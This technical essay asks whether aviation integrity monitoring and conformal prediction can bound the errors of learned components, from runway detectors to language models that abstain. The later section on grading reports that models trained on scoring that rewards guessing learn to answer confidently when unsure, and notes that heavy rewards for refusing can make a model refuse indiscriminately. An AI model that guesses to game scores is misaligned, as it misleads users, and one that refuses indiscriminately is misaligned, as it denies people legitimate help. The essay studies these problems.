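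Bosdelekidis, Johansen and colleagues, in *Solution Separation-based Integrity Monitor for Integrated GNSS/IMU/Camera Navigation*, use the network only to predict from the images when a camera-based position is likely to be wrong, so that the integrity monitor has fewer combinations of faults to check. On driving data from three cities, the resulting bounds performed about as well as those from checking the full list of combinations. The risk budget must still account for any camera faults the network misses, so the designer needs to know how often it misses them.

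Conformal prediction uses past examples with known answers to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It also needs no separate fault probability, because faults in the past examples count among the errors. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied it to points that a network locates on an object. For each point, they draw a circle or ellipse in the image, sized so that all the points fall inside their shapes in, say, 90% of cases. They then find every position and orientation of the object that fits all the shapes. This set contains the true position and orientation at least as often, and its extent gives a worst-case error.

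Their method needs no assumption that errors are Gaussian or that points fail independently. If the network tends to misplace all the points together, the past examples will include such cases, which RAIM could not detect. But a 90% guarantee permits one failure in ten, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed in the runway simulation. The bounds can also be very loose. When the shapes were large, some rotation bounds reached 180 degrees, which rules out no orientation. Yang and Pavone also warn that the guarantee typically fails if the past examples are successive frames of a single video, which is how a camera on an approaching aircraft would record them.

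Zouzou and colleagues, several of them from Airbus, applied conformal prediction to the boxes that detectors draw around runways. A box that cuts off a corner of the runway causes serious problems for later stages. Ordinary detectors' boxes overlapped the runway well but rarely enclosed all of it. Enlarging the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels on each side made them enclose the whole runway 74% to 77% of the time. This met the guarantee, but the target was only 70%, which allows boxes to cut off part of the runway in up to three images in ten.

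### What aviation regulators ask for

European and American regulators are still working out how to approve learned components. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

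In a paper for ICAO, EASA says a developer must show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which it is designed. The evidence EASA expects includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, controls on the quality and representativeness of data, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. For a runway network, a measured fault rate would be most useful in making that link, because the safety assessment depends on how often the component fails and under what conditions.

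The American position is similar. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, and treats systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US national transport library, found that it was still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

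The FAA also wants developers to use data from systems in service to find problems quickly. But according to the roadmap, as reported by Unmanned Airspace, developers must assure the safety of each update, which limits how often they can release one. For a runway network, they would also have to measure the fault rate again with each update.

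## Can conformal prediction supply the protection level?

Conformal prediction can bound the error of almost any AI model at a chosen failure rate, even if the model is poor. It doesn't require a list of faults or an assumption that errors are Gaussian. The runway boxes and object positions in the last section used failure rates of 30% and 10%. A bound at aviation's 10⁻⁷ would require about ten million examples with known answers. The failure rate is also guaranteed only as an average over easy and hard cases.

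### From past errors to a bound

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. A developer trains a model, then takes a calibration set of examples that have known answers and were not used in training. Suppose the model is a network that locates one corner of a runway, the calibration set has 999 images, and the developer accepts a failure rate of 10%.

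1. The developer chooses a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits the model's output. Here it is the distance in pixels from the predicted corner.
2. For each of the 999 images, the developer computes the score of the true corner.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration cases, α is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a rate of 10%, k is 900. Say the 900th smallest score is 2.4 pixels.
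4. For a new image, the system returns every answer whose score is 2.4 or less. This prediction set is a circle with a radius of 2.4 pixels around the predicted corner.

The same steps work for labels. The score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to a label. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%, which may be one label, several or none.

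A fixed radius is the same for a sharp image and a foggy one. If the network also estimates a standard deviation σ for each image, the developer can divide each error by its σ and use the ratio as the score. If the 900th smallest ratio is 2.5, the radius for a new image is 2.5 times that image's σ. This also corrects one of the problems with the runway protection levels, which were too small whenever the network's σ was too small. If every σ is half what it should be, every ratio doubles and the radius stays the same.

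Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even with a bad score, but a bad score can make the sets too large to be useful.

### Why the promise holds

The proof works only if the 999 calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. The new image's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 900 smallest. If it is, at most 899 calibration scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 900th smallest calibration score, and the true corner is inside the circle.

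*Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) extends the proof to tied scores by giving each one a random number to break the tie.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case also takes a place in the ranking. With ten calibration cases, a new score has only a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of falling at or below the 9th smallest score, so the formula sets the threshold for 90% at the 10th.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter what the network is or how its errors are distributed.

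### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. One set might happen to contain mostly easy images, which would make the threshold too small for every image that follows. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (a stronger condition than exchangeability) and no scores tie, the true coverage of a given threshold follows a known distribution:

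coverage ~ Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1))

With 999 calibration cases, coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, and nearly half give less than 90%. With 99 cases, the range is 83% to 95%.

For a protection level, the developer would want to know the coverage that results from the calibration set actually drawn. An aircraft fleet might use one threshold for years, and if it were too small, every flight would be exposed to the extra risk. The developer can allow for this by choosing a slightly larger threshold. With 999 calibration cases, taking about the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th gives 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls this kind of statement a calibration-conditional certificate.

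### Which sets are small enough to use?

Most of the navigation terms have a counterpart here:

| Navigation | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|
| Protection level | Size of the prediction set, such as a radius or a number of labels |
| Alert limit | Largest set the task can use |
| Permitted risk that the bound fails | Failure rate α |
| Service available | The set is no larger than the limit |
| List of faults and their probabilities | Calibration set |

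A prediction set can be correct even when it is too large to use. Similarly, Hu and colleagues treat a protection level as a valid bound even when it exceeds the alert limit.

The sets that pass can miss the true corner at a rate higher than α. Suppose the network processes 1,000 new images, its sets miss the true corner in 100 of them, and 400 sets are within an alert limit of 3 pixels. All 100 misses could be among those 400, which would make the failure rate for usable outputs 25%. In general, this failure rate can be as high as α divided by the share of outputs that pass.

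This could easily happen with the σ-based score. When the network is badly wrong but estimates a small σ, the prediction set is small enough to pass the alert-limit check but likely to miss the true value.

Whether this breaks the guarantee depends on which images are counted. Across all images, the probability that a set passes and misses the true label is still at most 10%. But aviation's limit applies whenever the system is declared available, so a comparable guarantee would have to hold among the outputs that pass.

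One remedy is to calibrate only on cases that meet the same selection rule as the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the chosen coverage among selected cases, provided the rule doesn't depend on the order of the cases. But selecting by set size is awkward, because the size depends on the threshold, which now depends on which cases are selected.

A developer could instead fix a cut-off for σ beforehand, say 1 pixel. If 400 of the 999 calibration images have a σ below it, the threshold is the 361st smallest of their 400 ratios. If that ratio is 3.6, some of the selected images have a radius of up to 3.6 pixels, which is over the limit. The developer then has to lower the cut-off, using separate data to choose the new one, because choosing it from the same 999 images would be another selection.

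Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, give methods for users who keep only the prediction sets that are small enough. These methods limit the expected share of kept sets that miss the right answer. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, derive the selection policy that would be best if the true probabilities were known, then adjust it so that the limit holds with a finite calibration set. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims for a stricter guarantee, that coverage holds for a case given that the rule selected it.

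Choosing between models causes a similar problem. If two models each produce sets with 90% coverage and the system always reports the smaller set, that set may miss the true answer up to 20% of the time. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, propose a way to choose between sets without losing the coverage guarantee.

### An average over easy and hard cases

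Even if the system reports every set, 90% coverage overall can hide very different rates. Suppose nine-tenths of images are easy and their sets miss 1% of the time, while sets for the other tenth miss 91% of the time:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

The promised coverage holds exactly across all the images, yet the bound is almost always wrong on the hard ones. Statisticians call coverage across all inputs marginal coverage, and coverage for a particular kind of input conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

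Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in text. They used one threshold to filter doubtful claims out of answers about inventions and landmarks. The guarantee held overall, but coverage was above the target for inventions and below it for landmarks.

Aviation's specific-risk rule forbids this kind of averaging over conditions the system could have observed. A conformal method would therefore need to guarantee 90% coverage for each input.

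If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs, no method can usefully do this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit the result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it as follows.

For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can imagine a second world that matches the real one except that one case in a billion is exactly x with answer y. Since x never otherwise occurs, y is always the right answer to x in that world. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input must therefore include y at least 90% of the time there. But a developer with 999 examples would almost certainly see the same data in both worlds, so the method must include y almost as often in the real one. The added case can be made as rare as we like, so the real-world rate must also be at least 90%.

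Since y could be anything, the set for x must contain each possible answer at least 90% of the time. For a numerical answer, the set is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A developer could do just as well by ignoring the data and returning every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

RAIM also gives no finite bound without assumptions about faults. In the conformal proof, the equivalent of an undetectable fault is a strange answer at an input nobody has tested.

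A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases, without specifying the groups in advance. A developer who wants 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases can get it by aiming for 99.5% overall, because even if all the failures fall in one such group, its failure rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this guarantee with substantially smaller sets on average. With this approach, keeping risk to aviation's level of 10⁻⁷ in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases would mean aiming for 10⁻⁹ overall.

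Coverage can hold within each group of cases if the developer names the groups beforehand. The developer sorts the calibration cases into, say, day, dusk and night, and computes a separate threshold for each. In the example above, the easy images would get a smaller bound and the hard ones a larger bound. The groups can also depend on the right answer, such as the type of object in an image. A label with fewer than about 1/α calibration examples then goes into every prediction set, because there are too few examples to rule it out.

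This is close to what WAAS's designers did when they separated satellite measurements by elevation, and it too works only if someone knows which conditions matter. The number of groups also grows quickly, since ten lighting conditions and ten kinds of weather make a hundred groups, each with its own calibration set. Coverage can still be uneven within a group.

Rubashevskii and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate how large the score tends to be for each prompt, then divide the score by that estimate. This brought coverage closer to the target for both inventions and landmarks. The overall guarantee still holds exactly, but they only measured the improvement in each category, and no theorem guarantees it for a new one.

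### Ten million cases

The threshold formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. The position k can't be larger than n, since there is no 1,000th score among 999. This requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite by convention and the set contains every possible answer. The guarantee then holds, but *Beyond Prediction Residuals* rightly calls it vacuous. If a developer wants separate limits above and below a predicted number, the smallest possible α doubles, according to *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026), so the same α requires roughly twice as many cases.

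At the minimum size, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set. For small α, there is about a 37% chance that the true failure rate of that threshold is above α. To reduce this chance to 5%, the developer needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, the same condition that gave the rule of three.

| Permitted failure rate | Cases for a finite bound | Cases for 95% confidence in that bound |
|---|---|---|
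| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | about 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9,999,999 | about 30 million |

So conformal prediction doesn't reduce the number of clean trials needed, which is still 30 million. But the developer doesn't have to guess a bound before the trials, because the largest error observed in them becomes the bound.

The runway network's validation set had 1,261 images. With that many, conformal prediction could give a finite bound only for failure rates of about 1 in 1,260 or higher. That minimum is roughly 8,000 times aviation's 10⁻⁷.

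Collecting ten million images may be feasible, but the answers would also have to be extremely accurate. If the people or programs that mark the corners make one gross mistake per 100,000 images, the calibration set would contain about a hundred such mistakes. The largest score would probably come from one of these, and the bound could be far too large to use.

Satellite designers avoid running so many trials by multiplying the probability of a fault by the chance of missing it. Conformal prediction could help with part of such an argument. If independent evidence showed that some condition affects one approach in 10,000, a bound that fails in one case in 1,000 under that condition would limit the condition's contribution to the total risk to 10⁻⁷ per approach. Calibrating that bound takes only 999 examples of the condition. But the designer would still need another argument for the other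 9,999 approaches, and evidence that the condition is that rare.

### Extrapolating into the tail

Another way around the minimum is to extrapolate the distribution of scores beyond the largest one observed. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, combine this with conformal prediction. They take the largest 5% of calibration scores and fit a curve to them, the generalised Pareto distribution:

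P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/b)^(−1/ξ)

Here S is a score, u is the point where the top 5% of scores begins, b sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly large scores become rarer. Under mild conditions, the upper tails of many distributions approach this shape as u increases. The developer can estimate b and ξ, then calculate a threshold for a risk far below 1/(n + 1).

Those estimates can be wrong, so Pasche and colleagues set the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval. They split the allowed risk roughly equally between the chance that the interval misses the true threshold and the chance that a score exceeds the limit even when the interval is correct. For a total risk of 10⁻⁵ with 1,000 calibration cases, this means using 50 scores to estimate a limit that future scores should exceed only about five times in a million, with about a five-in-a-million chance that the interval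 is wrong.

They simulated calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases and risks from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds in most scenarios. Extrapolating without the confidence interval often gave bounds that were too small. The most cautious version met its target in every scenario when the underlying model already knew the true distribution. But in the hardest scenario the calculation had numerical problems in 85% of attempts, so they recommend a less cautious substitute when this happens. With a trained neural network, even the recommended method slightly missed the target at a risk of 10⁻⁵ with the largest calibration set.

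Pasche and colleagues also tested their method on the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using 10 years of daily data for calibration and 38 for testing. At the two strictest confidence levels, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds, while their method gave finite bounds that met the target. The strictest level allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day, which would produce only 1.4 failures on average in 38 years, so even a test with no failures could not rule out a risk twice as high. They left out data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much.

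The guarantee is also weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, which meets its target with a calibration set of any size. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes the weaker guarantee as dependent on certain assumptions and asymptotic, meaning that the method approaches its target as the calibration set grows.

For AI models, the most doubtful assumption is that rarer errors will follow the pattern of the errors in the calibration set. Suppose a runway network is normally accurate to within a few pixels, but once in 100,000 images it mistakes a taxiway for the runway, an error of 200 pixels. A calibration set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. The fitted curve would then describe only the small errors, and might give a bound of 15 pixels at a risk of 10⁻⁷. The true risk of exceeding that bound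 would be at least 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher.

WAAS's designers extrapolated too, but they relied on physical knowledge of the errors and a separate list of faults. A developer who extrapolates a network's scores needs comparable evidence about the network's faults. Much of the appeal of conformal prediction was that it did not require such evidence.

### Bounding an average loss

Testing only whether the set contains the right answer is too crude for some outputs. If a network marks the runway's pixels in an image, this test treats missing one pixel the same as missing the whole runway. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no test with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of the runway's pixels that the network misses.

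The developer needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious, for example by enlarging the marked region. The loss must never rise as λ increases. The developer then chooses the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the largest possible loss on the new case. With 999 images and a target of 10%, the total calibration loss can be no more than 99. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows 99 misses and gives the 900th smallest score again.

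Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the new case is then at most α. If the developer could include the new case in the calculation, exchangeability would make its expected loss equal to the average over all the cases. Adding 1 for its unknown loss can only make λ more cautious, which can't increase the loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the new case's loss may be much smaller than 1 at cautious settings, and uses this to make the method less conservative. The result is still a limit on the expected loss.

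The proof can fail if greater caution sometimes increases the loss. Enlarging the region leaves out less of the runway but includes more grass, so a loss that counts both mistakes could rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which many settings are equally bad but one looks good on the calibration set by luck. For 50 calibration cases and 100 settings that each fail independently 20% of the time, its formula gives an expected loss of about 17%, against a target of 10%. More calibration cases reduce the problem.

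Even when the guarantee holds, an expected loss is a poor substitute for an alert limit. An average loss of 10% could mean that the network leaves out a tenth of the runway in every image, or that it misses one runway in ten and finds the rest perfectly. An average position error of 1 metre could come from a steady 1 metre, or from 100 metres on one approach in a hundred and no error on the rest. An alert limit of 40 metres would allow the steady error but not the 100-metre one.

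Limiting the expected loss also limits large losses to some extent. If the expected loss is at most α, the probability of a loss of t or more is at most α/t. With a 10% target, the network could leave out at least half the runway in up to 20% of images. To limit the probability of a complete miss to 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to set α to 10⁻⁷ and, as before, would need ten million cases because of the added 1 in the formula.

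Other methods target the tail of the loss distribution directly. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the loss at a chosen quantile, which is closest to a protection level, from the average loss beyond that quantile. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to this tail average, but the losses must still be exchangeable and never rise as caution increases. Both measures are better suited to rare large errors than an overall average is, but they can't reveal errors that are missing from the data. If one case in ten million has the largest possible loss, a calibration set of 10,000 cases has about a 99.9% chance of containing none, so a method that assumes nothing about the tail can't rule such cases out.

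## Can declining to answer play the part of an unavailability flag?

A receiver withdraws its position when its error bound is too large for the operation, and a language model can do something similar by declining to answer. For short factual questions, declining is simpler than the prediction sets in the last section because the system returns either one answer or none. The user then needs to know how often the system is wrong when it does answer.

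### When is an answer worth giving?

Statisticians call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to give it. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter system can lower its selective error, but it answers fewer questions.

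*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) traces the best possible rule for refusing questions back to work by Chow in 1970 and by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, d for a refusal and 0 for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, the average penalty for giving it is p, so the system should answer when p is below d and refuse when p is above d. For example, if the penalty for passing an X-ray to a radiologist is a tenth of the penalty for misreading it, the system should read the X-ray itself only when its chance of error is below 10%.

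Chow's rule requires p, which is unknown in practice. Developers instead use a score, such as how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. The system gives an answer only if its score passes a threshold. The score need not be a true probability, as long as wrong answers tend to score worse than right ones.

Even a perfect score can't avoid refusals if the model is often wrong. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, α the selective error the developer will accept, and a the answer rate. At best, every refused question is one the model would have got wrong. So

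μ ≤ αa + (1 − a)

and the share of refusals, 1 − a, must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* applies this to a standard test of picking out names in news text. With a target of 10%, a model with an error rate of 24% must refuse at least 15.6% of cases, and a smaller model with an error rate of 42% must refuse at least 35.6%.

When α is as small as aviation's 10⁻⁷, the minimum share of refusals is almost exactly μ. To reach 99% availability, the lowest level ICAO requires, a model would have to be right at least 99% of the time before it refused anything, and its score would have to identify nearly every error.

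### From a score to a bound

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance and runs the system on a calibration set. It answers 400 of the questions and gets them all right. The 95% upper bound on its selective error comes from the same equation as the rule of three:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.75%. If 4 of the 400 answers had been wrong, the observed error rate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.3%.

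Only answered questions count towards the 400. A system that answers a quarter of its questions must be asked 1,600 to produce 400 answers, and a bound of 10⁻⁷ would take about 120 million questions instead of 30 million.

The 0.75% also depends on the developer having chosen the threshold before seeing the results. If the developer instead tries a hundred thresholds on the same questions and keeps the most generous one that passes, that threshold may have passed by luck, like the best-looking of the hundred equally bad settings in the last section. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this problem from the question of whether the score is any good, since a threshold can pass by luck even when the score is excellent.

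*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) corrects for trying several thresholds by dividing δ, the permitted chance that the whole procedure gives a wrong bound, among them. The developer lists K thresholds before looking at the outcomes and tests each one at δ/K. With 100 thresholds and δ at 5%, each is tested at 0.05%, and 400 answers without an error then support a bound of 1.9% on the error rate instead of 0.75%. To avoid this looser bound, a developer can choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another, where the simple calculation applies.

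### Which probability should be small?

Integrity risk in navigation is a joint probability: the error is too large *and* no timely alert follows. For a system that answers or refuses, the equivalent is the probability that it answers and is wrong:

P(answered and wrong) = P(wrong, given that it answered) × P(answered)

A system can therefore make the joint probability small by hardly ever answering. Take two invented systems, each facing 1,000 questions:

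| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Joint error | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 900 | 18 | 1.8% | 2% |
| System B | 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% |

System B looks safer by the first measure, but its answers are no better than a coin toss.

In aviation, joint risk and the risk when the service is available hardly differ. If a service is available 99% of the time, dividing the joint risk by 0.99 raises it by about 1%. But if a language model answers a quarter of its questions, its selective error (the share of its answers that are wrong) is four times its joint error (the share of all questions that it answers wrongly).

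*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the selective error is more useful than the joint error, because the user can see whether the system answered. This seems right for anyone reading an answer. A hospital that wants to limit the total harm from a system might reasonably care about the joint error, but it would then also have to count the harm from refusals.

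The joint probability is easier to guarantee than the selective error. Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and the joint probability qualifies because refusing one more question can't create a wrong answer. Selective error can rise, for example from 2% to 4% if 2 answers in 100 are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 50 right ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) concludes that the standard theorem can't be applied directly to selective error. According to Xu and colleagues, Abbasi Yadkori and others used conformal risk control for abstention in 2024 to bound the joint probability.

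### What the 2026 methods guarantee

Dong and Shinnou bound the selective error itself. Their theorem applies if the calibration and future questions come from the same distribution and the model stays fixed. With probability at least 1 − δ, either the method finds no acceptable threshold, or the selective error at the threshold it returns is at most α.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer. The seven models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the results illustrate the method but don't show what current models can do. For each model, they randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The answer rates below are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

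| Test and model | Error rate if it answers everything | Answer rate with α = 5% | Answer rate with α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | almost 100% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% (none found in 34 splits) | 52% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66% | 87% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4% (none found in 86 splits) | 13% |

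These refusal rates are far above the theoretical minimum. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, LLaMA-3.1-8B would need to refuse only about 7% of questions if its score ranked every wrong answer last. It refused 28%. Qwen2.5-14B makes fewer errors but refused 38%, which suggests that its score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler upper bound, Hoeffding's, but with a 5% limit on TriviaQA it yielded no threshold for six of the seven models. Even for 400 answers without an error, Hoeffding's formula gives an upper bound of 6.1%.

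Most observed error rates were below their targets. The clearest exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, whose error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5% across the 14 splits where it got a threshold with a 5% limit. One would expect this if it got a threshold mostly when the calibration questions happened to make it look more accurate than it was.

The experiments also skip the correction for trying many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou justify this by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction because it tests the thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm tests every score in the calibration set, even after a failure, and keeps the largest one that passes, so their theorem doesn't cover the thresholds in the table. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on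 held-out data, but doesn't claim a conformal guarantee.

A guarantee about errors also depends on who decides what counts as an error. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated it at least 0.6 similar to the reference answer. A sentence with the wrong year can be very similar to one with the right year. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines the same problem in systems that turn questions into database queries, where the labels used to judge the queries determine the risk the developer reports.

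Xu and colleagues start from the other end. Their developer chooses an answer rate, and the method then calculates a lower bound on how many of the answers are right. Suppose the calibration set has 999 questions, the model answers 600 of them correctly, and the developer wants it to answer half of all questions in future. The threshold is the 500th lowest uncertainty score. If 420 of the 600 right answers fall within it, Bayes' rule gives

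P(right, given that it answered) ≥ (420/601) / (0.5 + 0.001) × (600/999) ≈ 84%

The last factor is the model's accuracy on the calibration set, which Xu and colleagues treat as its true accuracy. An estimate from 999 questions could easily be off by 3 percentage points, so the bound is less firm than their term "finite-sample guarantee" suggests.

They tested the method on six datasets covering factual questions, school science, arithmetic and common sense, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and answer rates from 10% to 90%. Their best reported average, which used a score derived from the model's internal workings, still left 25% of answers wrong. Designing a navigation system this way would mean fixing its availability first and accepting whatever integrity risk followed, the reverse of aviation's priorities.

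### How often current models guess

A current model can also decline without any threshold, simply because its training has taught it to say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do this. The test has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one that models take without tools such as web search. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

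wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

So the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

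A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly. Users don't know which questions those are, so they need the selective error, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the missing figures can be estimated. The table counts partial answers as refusals.

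| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Answer rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but its answers are more reliable because it knows more. Gemini 4 Argon gives the most reliable answers of the four, though it answers only half the questions. The firm removed questions that models found too easy, so those that remain are harder than most that people ask, and error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

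Nobody has guaranteed any of these rates, and they can change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor scored 59%. The rate can also depend on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high, so a developer who calibrates a threshold at one setting would have to recalibrate it for the other.

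### Why grading can reward guessing

Most tests of language models count right answers and treat a refusal the same as a mistake. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will get a model that guesses. Kalai and others made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same case when it launched AA-Omniscience, and blamed every major evaluation dataset for the problem.

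The remedy is to take marks off for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 mark, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer loses k marks, an answer with probability q of being right earns

q − k(1 − q)

on average, which is positive only when q is above k/(1 + k). This is Chow's rule again, with marks instead of costs. The firm's net score uses k = 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. To make it hold back below 90%, the examiner would have to take off 9 marks for each wrong answer, and below 99%, 99 marks. At aviation's 10⁻⁷, one mistake would have to wipe out about ten million right answers.

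Any such scheme needs a penalty suited to the task. Artificial Analysis accepts that an attempt that might fail is still useful in some work, such as coding a new feature. Xu and colleagues warn that a model rewarded too heavily for refusing may refuse indiscriminately, which is one reason they prefer to add a threshold after training.

The hallucination rate is also an odd target, because it can rise when a model learns more right answers. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the right answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now refuses. It would give no more wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, because it would have the same number of wrong answers out of a smaller pool of questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm's overall index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%, so on the rounded figures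 the model's index score would fall slightly.

### What the user falls back on

A crew that loses satellite guidance can use another landing aid or abandon the approach. Pilots practise this, and airlines plan fuel for it, which is largely why aviation can be much stricter about integrity than about continuity.

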